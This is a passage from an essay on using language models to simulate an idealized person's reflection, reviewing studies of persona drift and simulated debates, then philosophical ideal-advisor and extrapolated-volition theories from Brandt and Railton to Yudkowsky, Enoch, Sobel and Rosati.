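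The researchers compared base and instruction-tuned versions of seven fairly small models on five collections of conversations. They scored how closely each set of generated messages resembled a set of human ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three of the collections, and the tuned models scored substantially lower. In one example, a traveller with a private list of wishes is asked how they are doing. The human and the base model both say they are fine, while the tuned model immediately asks for outdoor seating and COVID-friendly places. Tuned simulators expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 wishes per message, depending on the model, compared with 0.9 for people. An assistant playing Ana might similarly turn a reluctant "no" into a clear position with four supporting reasons.

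Base models have their own problems, such as wandering off topic and losing track of what the speaker wants. Kang and colleagues therefore propose a "tandem" method, in which a base model writes several possible replies and an instruction-tuned model picks one without rewriting it. The method gave the best overall results in their tests. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, goes further and attributes much of the reported failure of simulations to having assistants play people.

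That may be right about how people talk, but the tests don't show that a base model would capture Ana's opinions, because they mostly measured whether messages resembled human messages in general. If a description leaves a trait open, a base model may fill it in differently each time, which Kang and colleagues regard as correct because the description fits many people. If Ana's letters never mention animals, the simulated Ana might oppose helping them in one run and support it in the next. That variation would at least show that the letters don't settle the question, whereas an assistant might give the same confident answer every time.

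Kang and colleagues also admit that both kinds of model struggle to leave out knowledge that the simulated person lacks. Base models are trained on encyclopedias too, and they reproduce many typical human errors but usually make them less often than people do. The researchers are working on a version of the tandem method in which the supervising model estimates how likely someone with a given background is to know a fact, and lets the base model use the fact with that probability.

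A much larger study supports their view of post-training. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from hundreds of psychological experiments with 208,021 participants. They measured how much probability models gave to participants' actual responses, and base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average differences were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training. But the instruction-tuning gap grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of one model family, even as the base models improved. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning, perhaps because post-training rewards correct answers where people often give wrong ones.

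Telling the models each participant's age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire scores made almost no difference for any kind of model tested, though the researchers did not test anything as detailed as a two-hour interview. Post-training can also make models more human-like when that is its purpose. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human responses from an earlier set of experiments, predicted people better on new tasks, by 0.28 standard deviations. Developers could therefore probably remove some of the assistant's influence, though improving a model of people in general doesn't make it a model of Ana in particular.

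### Staying in character

Simulating reflection requires a model to stay in character for a long time. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play fictional characters, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. The models gradually lost the characters' knowledge and style, especially when users asked for recipes and travel plans rather than about the characters themselves. Their personality scores moved from the characters' towards those of the same models with no character to play. The conversations were well within the length the models could process, so the character descriptions were still available to them.

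One proposed explanation is that the description of the person loses influence as other text accumulates. If a model has a 6,500-word interview with Ana and writes 100,000 words of reflection in her name, the interview is only about 6% of the total, and the rest is the model's own writing.

Reminders and corrections can help a model stay in character. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, ran 1,200 conversations in which models played students with ADHD. Repeating the full description during the conversation reduced drift out of character by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Specific corrections from a second model, which had information on how the student's behaviour had changed since the start, reduced it by 87%.

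Models can also drift away from the default assistant, as *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports they did in conversations that resembled therapy or were about the nature of AI. Those models weren't playing anyone in particular, but the result suggests that subtracting a fixed "assistant bias" from Ana's answers wouldn't work, since the bias can depend on the topic.

A simulation can also be stable but wrong. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) describes simulated people with value profiles from the World Values Survey. Even in the least stable model, only 6.4% of the simulated people drifted by the stricter measure, yet many with moderate profiles ended up with less moderate values. The measure compares their first two conversations with their whole history, so it misses any distortion present from the start.

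### Simulated debates

Debates put more pressure on a simulated person's views. *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which simulated Republicans and Democrats discussed guns, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. A third participant was told only "You are an American", so its answers indicated the model default (what the model says when not asked to simulate anyone). During the debates, the partisans moved towards this participant's position, and they did so even when the researchers left the participant out. Even pairs of Republicans became more moderate together, whereas like-minded people often become more extreme. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to have different political views, the simulated partisans shifted towards those views, although their descriptions had not changed.

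The models in that experiment date from 2023, but newer ones have a similar problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* used six recent models to run debates among groups of six simulated Koreans. Between 35% and 50% of participants changed sides within three rounds. In a control condition, participants wrote speeches without seeing anyone else's, yet with five of the six models, these groups ended up with nearly the same split of opinion as the groups that debated. On six of seven questions, the result also changed little whether a group began united on one side, united on the other or evenly split. If a simulated Ana would reach the same conclusion whichever view she started with, that conclusion probably reflects the model more than it reflects her.

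The researchers also compared simulated citizens with participants in a real 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. Among real participants who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after studying the issue and 59.2% after three days of discussion. With all six models, the simulated groups ended with majorities against resuming. The models' knowledge included the real panel's recommendation to resume, so a lack of that information doesn't explain the failure. But the simulation used only five facts about each person besides their survey answer, and it provided no experts to question.

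Other recent studies found differences between models. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave simulated people firm commitments on a policy issue. In the five models tested without discussion, every simulated person kept their side for 20 rounds. With discussion, the opposing camps stayed apart in GPT-4.1 but not in the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) found that models without an assigned side settled at different characteristic positions. When assigned a side, some moved towards the middle, some opponents became supporters, and Grok 4.1 remained strongly supportive.

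Findings conflict on whether simulated people change their minds on their own, possibly because prompts differ in how firmly they state those people's views. In the Korean study, simulated participants often changed sides when the prompt didn't state their starting position, but much less often when it restated that position in a single line.

### Why more simulated time can mean more of the model

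Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, offer a simple model of how such drift could work. Each participant in a discussion moves partly towards the others and partly towards a hidden "anchor", which represents the language model's own belief. For someone reflecting alone, their equation reduces to:

new view = old view + β × (anchor − old view)

Suppose Ana's view on helping wild animals is 2 on a seven-point scale, the model's anchor is 6, and β is 0.34. Her simulated view would be 3.4 after one round of reflection, 4.9 after three and 5.5 after five. By then, only an eighth of the original difference between her view and the anchor would remain. If β were zero, she would stay at 2 indefinitely, much like the committed people in the study by Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues.

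The value 0.34 is the average that Pokharel and Dantu estimated for Llama-3.1-70B, but their models were diagnosing diseases, not playing people. For Llama, the equation explained 44% of the variation in how views changed in new runs, compared with about 5% for equations without a hidden anchor. For a second model it did no better on average than those equations, and for a third it did much worse. The example shows how a longer simulation could add more of the model's own influence, but it doesn't establish that this always happens.

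The model's own writing can add to the effect. In the Korean study, researchers showed simulated citizens an argument against their current position. When the researchers labelled it as the citizens' own previous turn, 81% to 93% changed sides, far more than when it came from another participant. So if a simulated Ana happens to write a paragraph in favour of helping wild animals, she may stick to that view later simply because the paragraph appears under her name.

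A builder could keep restating Ana's original view, but that might also stop her from reconsidering it. The corrections that Leins and colleagues used pulled each student back towards their initial behaviour. That makes sense for a student whose condition shouldn't change during a chat, but Ana is supposed to change her view if she finds good enough reasons. It may then be hard to tell whether those reasons moved her or the model reverted to its own habits. *MicroVerse* (2026) gives the example of a ruthless character who starts making kind remarks, perhaps because of the model's training rather than a change in the character.

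To correct only the wrong changes, a model would need a good idea of how someone like Ana changes her mind over a year. Kang and colleagues point out that most of the dialogue in training data is short, and that records covering months or years, such as diaries, are rare. So models have had much less chance to learn how people's opinions develop than what those opinions are at a given moment.

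## What ideal-advisor and extrapolated-volition views add to the person

Even if a model could predict every way Ana might change her mind, someone would still have to decide which changes count as improvements. This includes deciding whether her year of thought should include the film of the fawn, and whether she should lose her old irritation with animal campaigners before she starts. Philosophers have worked on questions like these since the nineteenth century, mostly because they wanted to say what is good for a person and found "whatever the person wants" an unsatisfactory answer.

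*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) gives two examples of how what people want can differ from what would benefit them. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would make her miserable. Someone else has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to, but would love it. Both problems seem to go away when we consider what people would want if they knew more.

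### Brandt and Railton on a person's good

Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill. On Mill's test, if a person fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, and not for moral reasons, that option is better for them. Henry Sidgwick later asked what someone would desire if they had a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like.

Richard Brandt turned this into a procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called it cognitive psychotherapy, although it needs no therapist. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when they matter. Brandt calls a desire rational if it survives this process or would be produced by it, and he proposes using "good" for what people rationally desire. Suppose Ana refuses to see a dentist because one frightened her when she was six.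 If her refusal would fade after she had pictured modern dentistry often enough, it is not rational in Brandt's sense. If it would persist, it is rational, even if it seems odd to others. Brandt also excludes influence from rewards, loaded language or another person's prestige, because he wants only facts and logic to change the person's desires.

Peter Railton goes further in *Moral Realism* (1986), imagining a version of the person who knows everything about their own body, mind, history and circumstances and can imagine any of it perfectly. He calls the actual person A and the improved one A+. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk, which reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated but doesn't know it. Whatever he believes, milk is hard to digest and would make him feel worse, while clear liquids would make him feel better.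 Lonnie-Plus knows this, and would want Lonnie to want clear liquids.

Railton also describes how Lonnie could come to want clear drinks without an advisor. He might happen to try a local lime soda, or the fizzy mineral water he had turned down before, and feel better. After several such trips he would come to like clear drinks when he is ill and to dislike milk. At first he would want the soda as a means to feeling better, and eventually for itself. Railton takes this as evidence that a person's good is a real part of the natural world, because that good helps explain how the person's desires develop.

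Metapsychology's *Facts, Values, and Norms*, a review of Railton's collected essays, stresses that what A+ would want for A depends on A's real-world dispositions. Milk is bad for Lonnie because of the state of his body that day, and another traveller might do well on it. An idealized simulation of Ana would therefore need many facts about the actual Ana, including some that she doesn't know and so couldn't have put in a letter or an interview.

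### Giving advice and setting an example

Railton's formula is about what A+ would want A to want, which is different from what A+ wants for himself. For example, Lonnie-Plus knows every language and doesn't need a phrasebook, but he would want Lonnie to carry one.

Michael Smith, who writes more about reasons for action than about a person's good, distinguishes an example model from an advice model. On the example model, people have reason to do whatever their fully rational selves would do. On the advice model, they have reason to do what their fully rational selves would advise their actual selves to do. Smith uses a case from Gary Watson to show why the difference matters. A squash player is so angry after a humiliating defeat that he wants to hit his opponent in the face with his racket. A fully rational player would walk over and shake hands. But if this player walks over, he will probably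 lose control and hit the man, so his fully rational self would advise him to keep his distance.

Whoever simulates an idealized Ana faces the same choice between asking her what she wants and asking her what she wants for the Ana who exists now. The informed Ana has no need to spend her evenings reading about ecology, but she may well want the actual Ana to do so. She may be comfortable with plans to remake the living world and still advise the actual Ana only to support some research and see what it finds. The advice model makes the answer more suitable for the person who receives it, but it doesn't guarantee that the advisor still cares about what that person cares about. Connie Rosati, among others, also disputes that a fully informed advisor would have any special authority over the actual Ana.

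Brandt and Railton both describe what is good for a person, but Ana's question about wild animals is not about her own good. An ideal advisor who cared only about her good might tell her to stop worrying about fawns and enjoy her retirement. That could be excellent advice without answering her question. Sobel notes that theorists since Mill have generally counted only some of a person's informed desires towards that person's good, since otherwise nobody could knowingly sacrifice their interests for someone else. He adds that it has proved difficult to say which ones. Railton treats morality separately, in terms of what would be rational from a social point of view that takes everyone's interests into account.

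### What Carlsmith's cases correct

A broader view, which Carlsmith calls idealizing subjectivism in *On the limits of idealized values*, covers both kinds of question. On this view, something has value in itself, relative to a person, if and only if the person would value it after some process of idealization, and because they would. To value something here can mean to want it, judge it good, be committed to it or plan for it. The "because" is essential, since someone could believe that well-informed people all admire kindness because they notice that it is good, whether or not anyone admires it. An idealizing subjectivist thinks kindness is good relative to these people because they would admire it.

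Ideal-advisor and extrapolated-volition views are attractive partly because they allow people to be wrong about their own values even if no values exist independently of people's attitudes. Carlsmith gives eight examples.

| Person | Now | Flaw | After idealization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfred | Wants his robot "puppy" to be happy | Factual mistake | Stops caring about it in that way |
| Betty | Feels passionately about a cause, in fact to impress a friend and fit in | Lack of self-knowledge | Rejects the feelings |
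| Cindy | Wants the highest average wellbeing | Weak argument | Wants the highest total instead |
| Denny | Leans towards a piano over saving lives | Lack of vividness | Wants to donate |
| Ernesto | Can't bring himself to cut off his trapped hand to save his life | Weakness of will | Wants himself to do it |
| Francene | Prefers three cities in a circle | Inconsistency | Ranks them in one order |
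| Giovanni | Has three moral intuitions that conflict | Inconsistency | Gives up one of them |
| Harriet | Wants a co-worker to fail and suffer, but wishes she didn't | Unwanted desire | Disowns the desire |

Of the people in Carlsmith's cases, only Alfred is plainly mistaken about how to get what he wants. He wants a conscious animal to be happy, and taking a robot to the park doesn't achieve that. Correcting him doesn't change his aim. Carlsmith says the other cases involve something more complicated.

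Denny is most like Alfred, but he already knows that his money would save lives. Imagining those lives changes how much they matter to him compared with the piano. Betty learns a fact about herself rather than about the cause, which may be just as worthy as she thought. Cindy's aim was the highest average wellbeing, so argument changes the aim itself. One awkward implication of that aim is that adding miserable people to a world can be good, provided they are slightly less miserable than everyone else. Ernesto knows that he has to cut off his hand to stay alive, but he needs to change how much weight he gives to his horror of doing it.

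Francene and Giovanni, the two people with inconsistent attitudes, show most clearly how much there is to choose. Francene's three preferences between cities are circular. She can make them consistent by giving up any one of them, and her favourite city will be New York, San Francisco or Los Angeles depending on which she gives up. Giovanni thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but all right to buy the suit when the money could save a distant child, and he sees no moral difference between the two. He has to give up at least one of these views to be consistent, but logic doesn't determine which. Carlsmith supposes that he would give up the third and accept that there is a difference. Another person with the same three intuitions might give up the second instead and stop buying expensive suits.

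Harriet has a sadistic desire and a wish to be rid of it, and idealization gives priority to the wish. Most people would approve, but it isn't obvious why a wish about one's own desires should take priority. Sobel mentions an argument by Smith that a theory on which reasons come only from desires gives no grounds for preferring such a wish to whichever desire is stronger.

Carlsmith contrasts these people with Clippy, an imaginary robot with the instruction to maximize paperclips written into a particular part of its program. Engineers could make Clippy more knowledgeable and intelligent, then check that the instruction was still there. But they would hardly need idealization to find out what Clippy values, because they could read the instruction. Human beings have no separate part that contains their values. They have a tangle of beliefs, habits and desires, and idealization has to produce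 a coherent set of values from it. So we can't define a good idealization as one that leaves the person's values unchanged, because on this view the person's values are whatever the idealization produces.

Carlsmith wonders whether the view appeals to people partly because they confuse it with correcting mistakes about means. The two are also easy to confuse in Ana's case. If all she wanted was for wild animals to fare well, learning how many fawns die may correct a mistake about means. When she weighs a nurse's duty to relieve pain against her belief in leaving nature alone, she is in Giovanni's position. Removing her irritation with campaigners would be more like removing Harriet's sadism, and would be justified in the same way only if Ana wanted to be rid of it.

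### Yudkowsky's clauses and the two Freds

Yudkowsky proposed extrapolated volition as a goal for a very powerful AI system. The AI would work out what humankind would wish if people had more knowledge, could think faster, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act on the wishes that agreed. But the extrapolation begins with individuals, and each of these conditions would change a person differently.

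*Knew more.* Fred asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky describes what goes wrong if Fred gets box A in four ways: he is disappointed, when he would have been happier with box B; he predictably looks back and wishes he had chosen differently; he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along; and he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was. All four are true in this example, so it hardly matters which one we mean.

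Even in this case, more knowledge may not settle what Fred wants. Suppose he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B and refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would still be indignant on finding box A empty. Yudkowsky calls his volition "muddled" because either box would leave part of what he wants unmet.

*Thought faster.* In Yudkowsky's banana example, the extra week of thought again improves only the means of getting the banana, which the person wants throughout. But the clause also covers greater intelligence, and a person who became intelligent enough might lose interest in bananas.

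The clause "were more the people we wished we were" deals directly with aims. Suppose Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes murder is wrong. Yudkowsky says killing Steve on Fred's behalf would not help Fred, even leaving aside that it would be wrong.

In a harder version, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. Yudkowsky imagines that we could look inside Fred's mind and see that he hates Steve and that his talk of protecting others is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and hopes one day to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He will eventually learn that no such beings exist, but his wish to be free of hatred will grow stronger over the years. With less hatred in him, Fred would reject the plan and be horrified that he had ever made it. Yudkowsky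 concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

This conclusion is attractive, but only some of the four reasons that applied to the boxes support it. Fred as he is might be quite satisfied with Steve dead, and would regret it only after he had changed. With the boxes, Fred wanted the diamond all along, but he has no similar underlying want here, because the person he hates is Steve. Fred's own wish to be less hateful supports the conclusion. Yudkowsky seems aware of the difference, since he rates this extrapolation as more distant from the present Fred than the one about the box. He uses "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred. He suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, we would find Fred's later regret no stranger than his regret over an empty box.

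The clause also depends on correctly identifying who Fred wishes to be. Yudkowsky admits that someone may be undecided about this, and that the uncertainty could affect hundreds or millions of their other decisions. Ana may want to be more compassionate and also more willing to leave things alone. If a simulation develops only the first wish, the simulated Ana will probably want to help wild animals, and she could still be accurately described as more like the person Ana wished to be.

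*Had grown up farther together.* Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation to include people's influence on one another, rather than predict who someone would become if they made all their decisions alone in a padded cell. He hopes it will include the social forces that make people kinder, but it might leave out others, such as the most appealing possible trash-talk television. For Ana, this would mean simulating her friends, her critics and perhaps a few ecologists, and any mistake about them could affect her conclusions. Language models don't seem ready for this, judging by the simulated Korean debates, where hearing the other participants made little difference.

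Yudkowsky adds that the extrapolation should proceed as we would wish it to. Before determining what Fred wants, it should determine which of his desires he would want counted. Fred might exclude his hatred, for example. This gives the person some control over the procedure, which Brandt and Railton do not explicitly provide for. But if an already improved Fred chooses which desires to include, someone else must have chosen the first improvements.

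### Saying what is good and finding out what to do

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper mainly describes what an AI should do rather than what is good, so people with very different ideas about value could support its proposal. Someone who believes in moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks might regard extrapolated wishes as good evidence of those facts, while an idealizing subjectivist would say that the idealized wishes make things valuable. Carlsmith makes a similar distinction about ordinary moral reflection, where people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until they fit. Some philosophers regard the result as a sign of what is valuable, and others think it determines what is valuable.

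If idealization is a way of finding out what is valuable for Ana, it can give a wrong answer, and a strange answer may be a reason to doubt the procedure. If her idealized wishes determine what is valuable for her, then a strange result of the right procedure can't be a mistake, and we can only ask whether the procedure was the right one.

An actual simulation can be wrong in either case. Railton's theory is about what the fully informed Ana would want, and a language model's output may not match that. So even an idealizing subjectivist should treat the output as fallible evidence about a hypothetical person.

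### Enoch's challenge

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asks what reason anyone who holds such a theory could have for idealizing at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It makes sense to idealize a way of finding something out when this makes it more likely to get at a truth that doesn't depend on it.
2. Idealizing theorists deny that there is any such truth about value. On their view, the idealized response is what makes something valuable.
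3. So they can't defend idealizing as a way of getting closer to the truth.
4. Their other defences are either ad hoc or assume an independent truth after all.
5. The thought that led them to base value on people's attitudes, that a person's good must have some connection with that person, favours the attitudes people actually have.
6. So they have no good reason to move from actual attitudes to idealized ones.

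Enoch illustrates the opening premise with a watch. Anyone who wants to know the time has reason to charge the battery and have the mechanism cleaned, because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a slow watch would be as good as any other.

The fourth premise rules out two defences in particular. The first is that idealizing gives more plausible answers about what is good for people. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many theories could be made to fit the same answers, so fitting them is not enough to support any one theory. The second follows David Lewis in pointing out that people who are unsure whether something would be good for them try to imagine it more fully. Enoch thinks they do this because they assume, perhaps wrongly, that there is an answer to discover.

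Enoch makes one exception, for a theorist who admits that ordinary thinking about value is confused on this point and proposes a revised version that keeps as much of it as possible. He accepts that such a theorist is in a better position to defend idealizing. Sobel replies that this is a large exception, because Brandt, Railton and Lewis all offered their accounts in that spirit.

### Sobel's reply and how far it reaches

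Sobel's main response is that idealizing gives people an accurate idea of what their options would be like. There are independent facts about that, but they aren't facts about value. He compares idealizing to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clear the person's palate between flavours, vary the order and make sure the person is equally hungry each time. They can do this without having a favourite in mind, and without believing that one flavour is best for the person regardless of what the person prefers.

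Sobel says that a desire formed with accurate information has more authority because a desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, for the thing as the person wrongly imagines it rather than for the thing itself. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart, for example, wants the marriage she imagines, which she can't have. He also doubts that theorists chose full information to get the answers they already wanted, since one of the most common complaints about their theories is that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want.

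He also rejects the fifth premise. Railton said that a conception of someone's good would be intolerably alienated if that good failed to engage them, but he meant engage them at least if they were rational and aware. A person who would love butter pecan ice cream needn't feel alienated from it just because they haven't tried it. Visitors ask locals which restaurants are good without feeling threatened that the answer might give them new desires. Actual desires can be more alien than informed ones, as when someone craves something they wish they didn't want.

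This is a convincing defence of giving people accurate information, but it covers only a few of Carlsmith's cases. It applies to Alfred, who has a false picture of his puppy, and arguably to Denny, who has too faint a picture of the lives he could save. But Francene may know exactly what all three cities are like, and Harriet may picture her co-worker's humiliation in perfect detail. Neither Giovanni's conflict nor Ernesto's failure of nerve comes from misunderstanding an option. Enoch's question therefore remains unanswered for most of the eight cases, and for Yudkowsky's clause about becoming the people we wish we were.

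Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, objects that Sobel's argument supports at best one part of a theory of a person's good and has no prospect of extending to moral or aesthetic value. Sobel believes it does extend to reasons for action. Ana's question illustrates the difficulty, because her own life would be much the same whether or not fawns starve in forests she never visits. A perfect forecast of her life would therefore tell her little about whether to help them. She also needs an accurate picture of the fawns' lives and a reason to give those lives a certain weight.

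Enoch's rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, again criticizes philosophers who base facts about value on our responses but count only some of them. He had already challenged Donald Hubin in a similar way. Hubin doesn't idealize at all. He gives authority only to what people actually want for its own sake, and uses information to find the means. Enoch asked why those desires should count and not others. Sobel answers that informed desires are truer to their objects, but a critic can still ask why that should give a desire authority over someone's life. At that point the two sides probably disagree about how much a theory of value has to explain.

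Kauppinen offers another reason to idealize, which he finds in David Hume and Adam Smith. When people act on their immediate reactions, they get into what they themselves consider trouble, such as poor health, garish wallpaper, broken marriages and neighbours who distrust them. So they learn to discount some reactions and rely on others, and an ideal point of view is the one that most reliably avoids the trouble. Which point of view is ideal depends on the trouble to be avoided. An advisor concerned with Ana's long-term interests would help her get what she wants for herself, while an informed and impartial spectator would help people with competing goals live together.

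This justifies more of the changes than Sobel's argument does. Harriet's sadism is likely to cause trouble at work, and Francene loses money every time she goes round her circle. But if the point of idealizing is to solve problems that people recognise as problems, there is little reason to continue once those are solved. Remaking Ana's mind on a vast scale would need a different justification. And because the impartial spectator's job is to prevent conflict between people, it is unclear what that spectator would say about animals, which can suffer without causing any such conflict.

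### Dorsey and the values a person already has

The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked that idealization can play very different roles in a theory of a person's good. He thinks subjectivism requires idealization, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose.

According to Kelley's *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism* (2021), most theorists replace a person's actual values with those the person would have if fully informed and rational. Dorsey instead keeps the actual values and uses idealization to define what it is to value something. On his account, people value something for themselves if they would believe it good for them once their beliefs about what is good for them were coherent and they had fully considered what the thing might be like.

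Dorsey ties a person's good to their values because people can have desires that are alien to them. A recovering addict may desire a drug without valuing it, and Dorsey thinks it would be perverse to say that taking it is therefore good for her. The two conditions rule out beliefs that don't reflect what someone values. Kelley imagines believing that being a philosopher would be good for him, but only because he associates the job with fame and fortune. If he would drop the belief after considering what philosophers' lives are like, he doesn't value being a philosopher now. He also doesn't value it if he thinks nothing philosophers do would be good for him and would drop the belief to make his views coherent.

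If Dorsey is right, hypothetical values don't override actual ones, so Enoch's question about why they should loses much of its force. A simulation of an idealized Ana would then be a way to find out what the present Ana values, and the builder could defend an unexpected answer as hers all along. But this argument relies heavily on a definition. Ana's beliefs could become coherent in several ways, as Giovanni's could, and it seems strained to say that she already valued whichever result she would eventually reach. Dorsey's account also concerns what is good for Ana herself, so it would need a companion theory to cover her view of wild animals.

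Kelley raises a different objection. Felicity, a philosophy professor, became convinced in graduate school that nothing is good or bad for anyone. She went on to have a happy marriage, loving children, good friends and a successful career, and died painlessly at eighty-five. The same arguments convinced Mallory, who then spent the rest of her life in a secret prison, where her captors tortured her every day. Both women have coherent beliefs, and we can suppose that full consideration would not change their minds. On Dorsey's account, nothing was good for Felicity after her conversion, and if we extend the account to harms in the obvious way, nothing was bad for Mallory after hers. Kelley thinks that no plausible adjustment to the idealizing conditions would avoid these results.

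The objection matters for a simulated Ana too. The real Ana has probably never considered whether anything is good for anyone, but a language model has been trained on arguments that nothing is, and a year of simulated study might well include them. If the simulated Ana found them persuasive, a builder who followed Dorsey would have to report that nothing is good for Ana, unless there was reason to think the real Ana would have found them less persuasive.

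## Whether a fully informed advisor could still speak for the person

Telling Ana how many fawns die changes her little. Ideal-advisor theories usually require an advisor who knows far more, including what it would be like for Ana to live each of the lives open to her, whether as a hermit, a campaigner or a doting grandmother. In the mid-1990s several philosophers argued that nobody could know all this and still speak for the person. One was Sobel, who argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that basing a person's good on full information doesn't work. He later defended idealizing against Enoch. The two positions are compatible, because accurate information about one option can improve a desire for it even if nobody could have accurate information about every option at once.

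### Advice that a person has no reason to heed

Connie Rosati made two arguments in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). The first, as Norlin (1995) presents it in a review, runs roughly as follows:

1. Something is good for a person only if it connects with what that person cares about.
2. To understand all of the person's options, the advisor may need emotional capacities that the person lacks.
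3. Those capacities can change what the advisor cares about, and so what the advisor wants for the person.
4. The person may not care what such an advisor wants.
5. So the advisor's wishes do not settle what is good for the person.

Suppose a person freely points out their friends' faults. To understand this way of living completely, the advisor has to feel the friends' discomfort, and may then want the person to be more tactful. But a person without empathy may dismiss that advice, as someone who hates chocolate would dismiss an imaginary chocolate-loving self's wish that they order the chocolate pie.

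Ana empathizes strongly with patients, but to be fully informed, her advisor might also have to know what a fawn's fear is like. Suppose the advisor comes to feel that fear as sharply as Ana feels a patient's pain, and wants her to spend her savings on helping deer. Ana could believe everything the advisor tells her about fawns and still wonder why someone with such different feelings should decide for her.

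For Rosati, it is enough that the person, when calm and aware of the available information, would care that their fully informed self wants something for them, even if the advice doesn't appeal to them immediately. Norlin points out that whether real people would care is an empirical question. The answer probably varies from person to person. A blunt man who wishes he were kinder has a reason to listen to a kinder version of himself, but a man who is proud of his bluntness may not.

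Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify people with their current motives, although people can have ideals that conflict with those motives. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that these ideals are themselves among a person's motives. This reply helps with the man who wishes he were kinder, but not with the proud one, who has no such ideal for the advisor to appeal to.

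Railton's advice model relies on what the advisor wants the actual person to want, but it supplies no standard for turning what the advisor wants for himself into advice for someone else. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, gives the example of a labourer with little schooling whose informed self has discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self need not want the labourer to take up mathematics. His wishes for the labourer could simply serve his own goals, as when a man hopes that his neighbour will clean their shared path more often. We could require the informed self to be benevolent, but that means wanting what is good for the labourer, which the theory was supposed to explain.

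Shemmer proposes that the advisor must be able to justify the advice, at least in principle, to the actual person. If the person couldn't follow the justification, someone they reasonably trust must be able to. An advisor who has had a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require can't reasonably expect his unconverted self to follow him. Carlsmith imagines a similar case in *On the limits of idealized values*, in which a novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. A fully informed advisor would have read it and might sincerely recommend selfishness, yet could struggle to give an altruist any reason to agree.

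This requirement would protect Ana from an advisor who had merely acquired new tastes. An ecologist she trusts could check an argument about deer populations, but no expert could confirm that she ought to feel a fawn's fear as the advisor does. But Shemmer concludes that what an advisor could reasonably recommend under this requirement falls short of what people ordinarily mean by a person's good.

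### One personality for very different lives

Rosati's second argument is that there could be no such advisor in the first place:

1. The advisor must fully appreciate very different lives and then prefer one of them.
2. Fully appreciating a life takes a certain kind of personality, and the personality that suits one life can prevent someone from appreciating another.
3. An advisor who could appreciate all the lives would have to change so completely from one to the next that no independent personality remained.
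4. Without an independent personality, the advisor has no basis for preferring one life to another.
5. So the idea of such an advisor is incoherent.

Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easier, because eating either one leaves your tastes unchanged. But someone choosing between a life of close attention to other people and a life of determined insensitivity is also choosing which feelings to develop. Neither life lets a person fully appreciate the other, whether that means how restful it is not to notice or what an insensitive person is missing.

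Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine, not impossible. Memory also lets people compare different parts of their lives on a small scale. Ana has grown slower and more patient since she left the ward, but she remembers it well enough to compare it with retirement.

But people remember their lives through the personality they have now. In *Phenomenal Well-Being*, Campbell (2006) considers an insensitive advisor who experiences many sympathetic lives from the inside, and then misjudges them because he is insensitive again whenever he looks back. Campbell thinks that so much experience of other viewpoints would make him less insensitive. It might well, but this reply to Rosati's second argument can raise her first again, because the advisor would then have become a sympathetic person, and the insensitive man he advises could ask why he should listen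 to him.

### How much information is enough

Norlin's more important point is that both arguments apply only if full information means everything there is to know about a person's options. A theory could instead be based on what people would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. An advisor with that knowledge would not need new emotions or a chameleon-like personality, and Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept such a theory.

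Don Loeb's *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) raises a difficulty for theories that limit the advisor's information to what the science of the person's day had established. The reason for such a limit is that learning everything relevant would take many lifetimes, but it makes what is good for people depend too much on when they live. In 1840 nobody knew that dirty water spreads cholera. An advisor limited to the science of 1840 would have had no objection to a contaminated pump, although drinking from it was bad for people.

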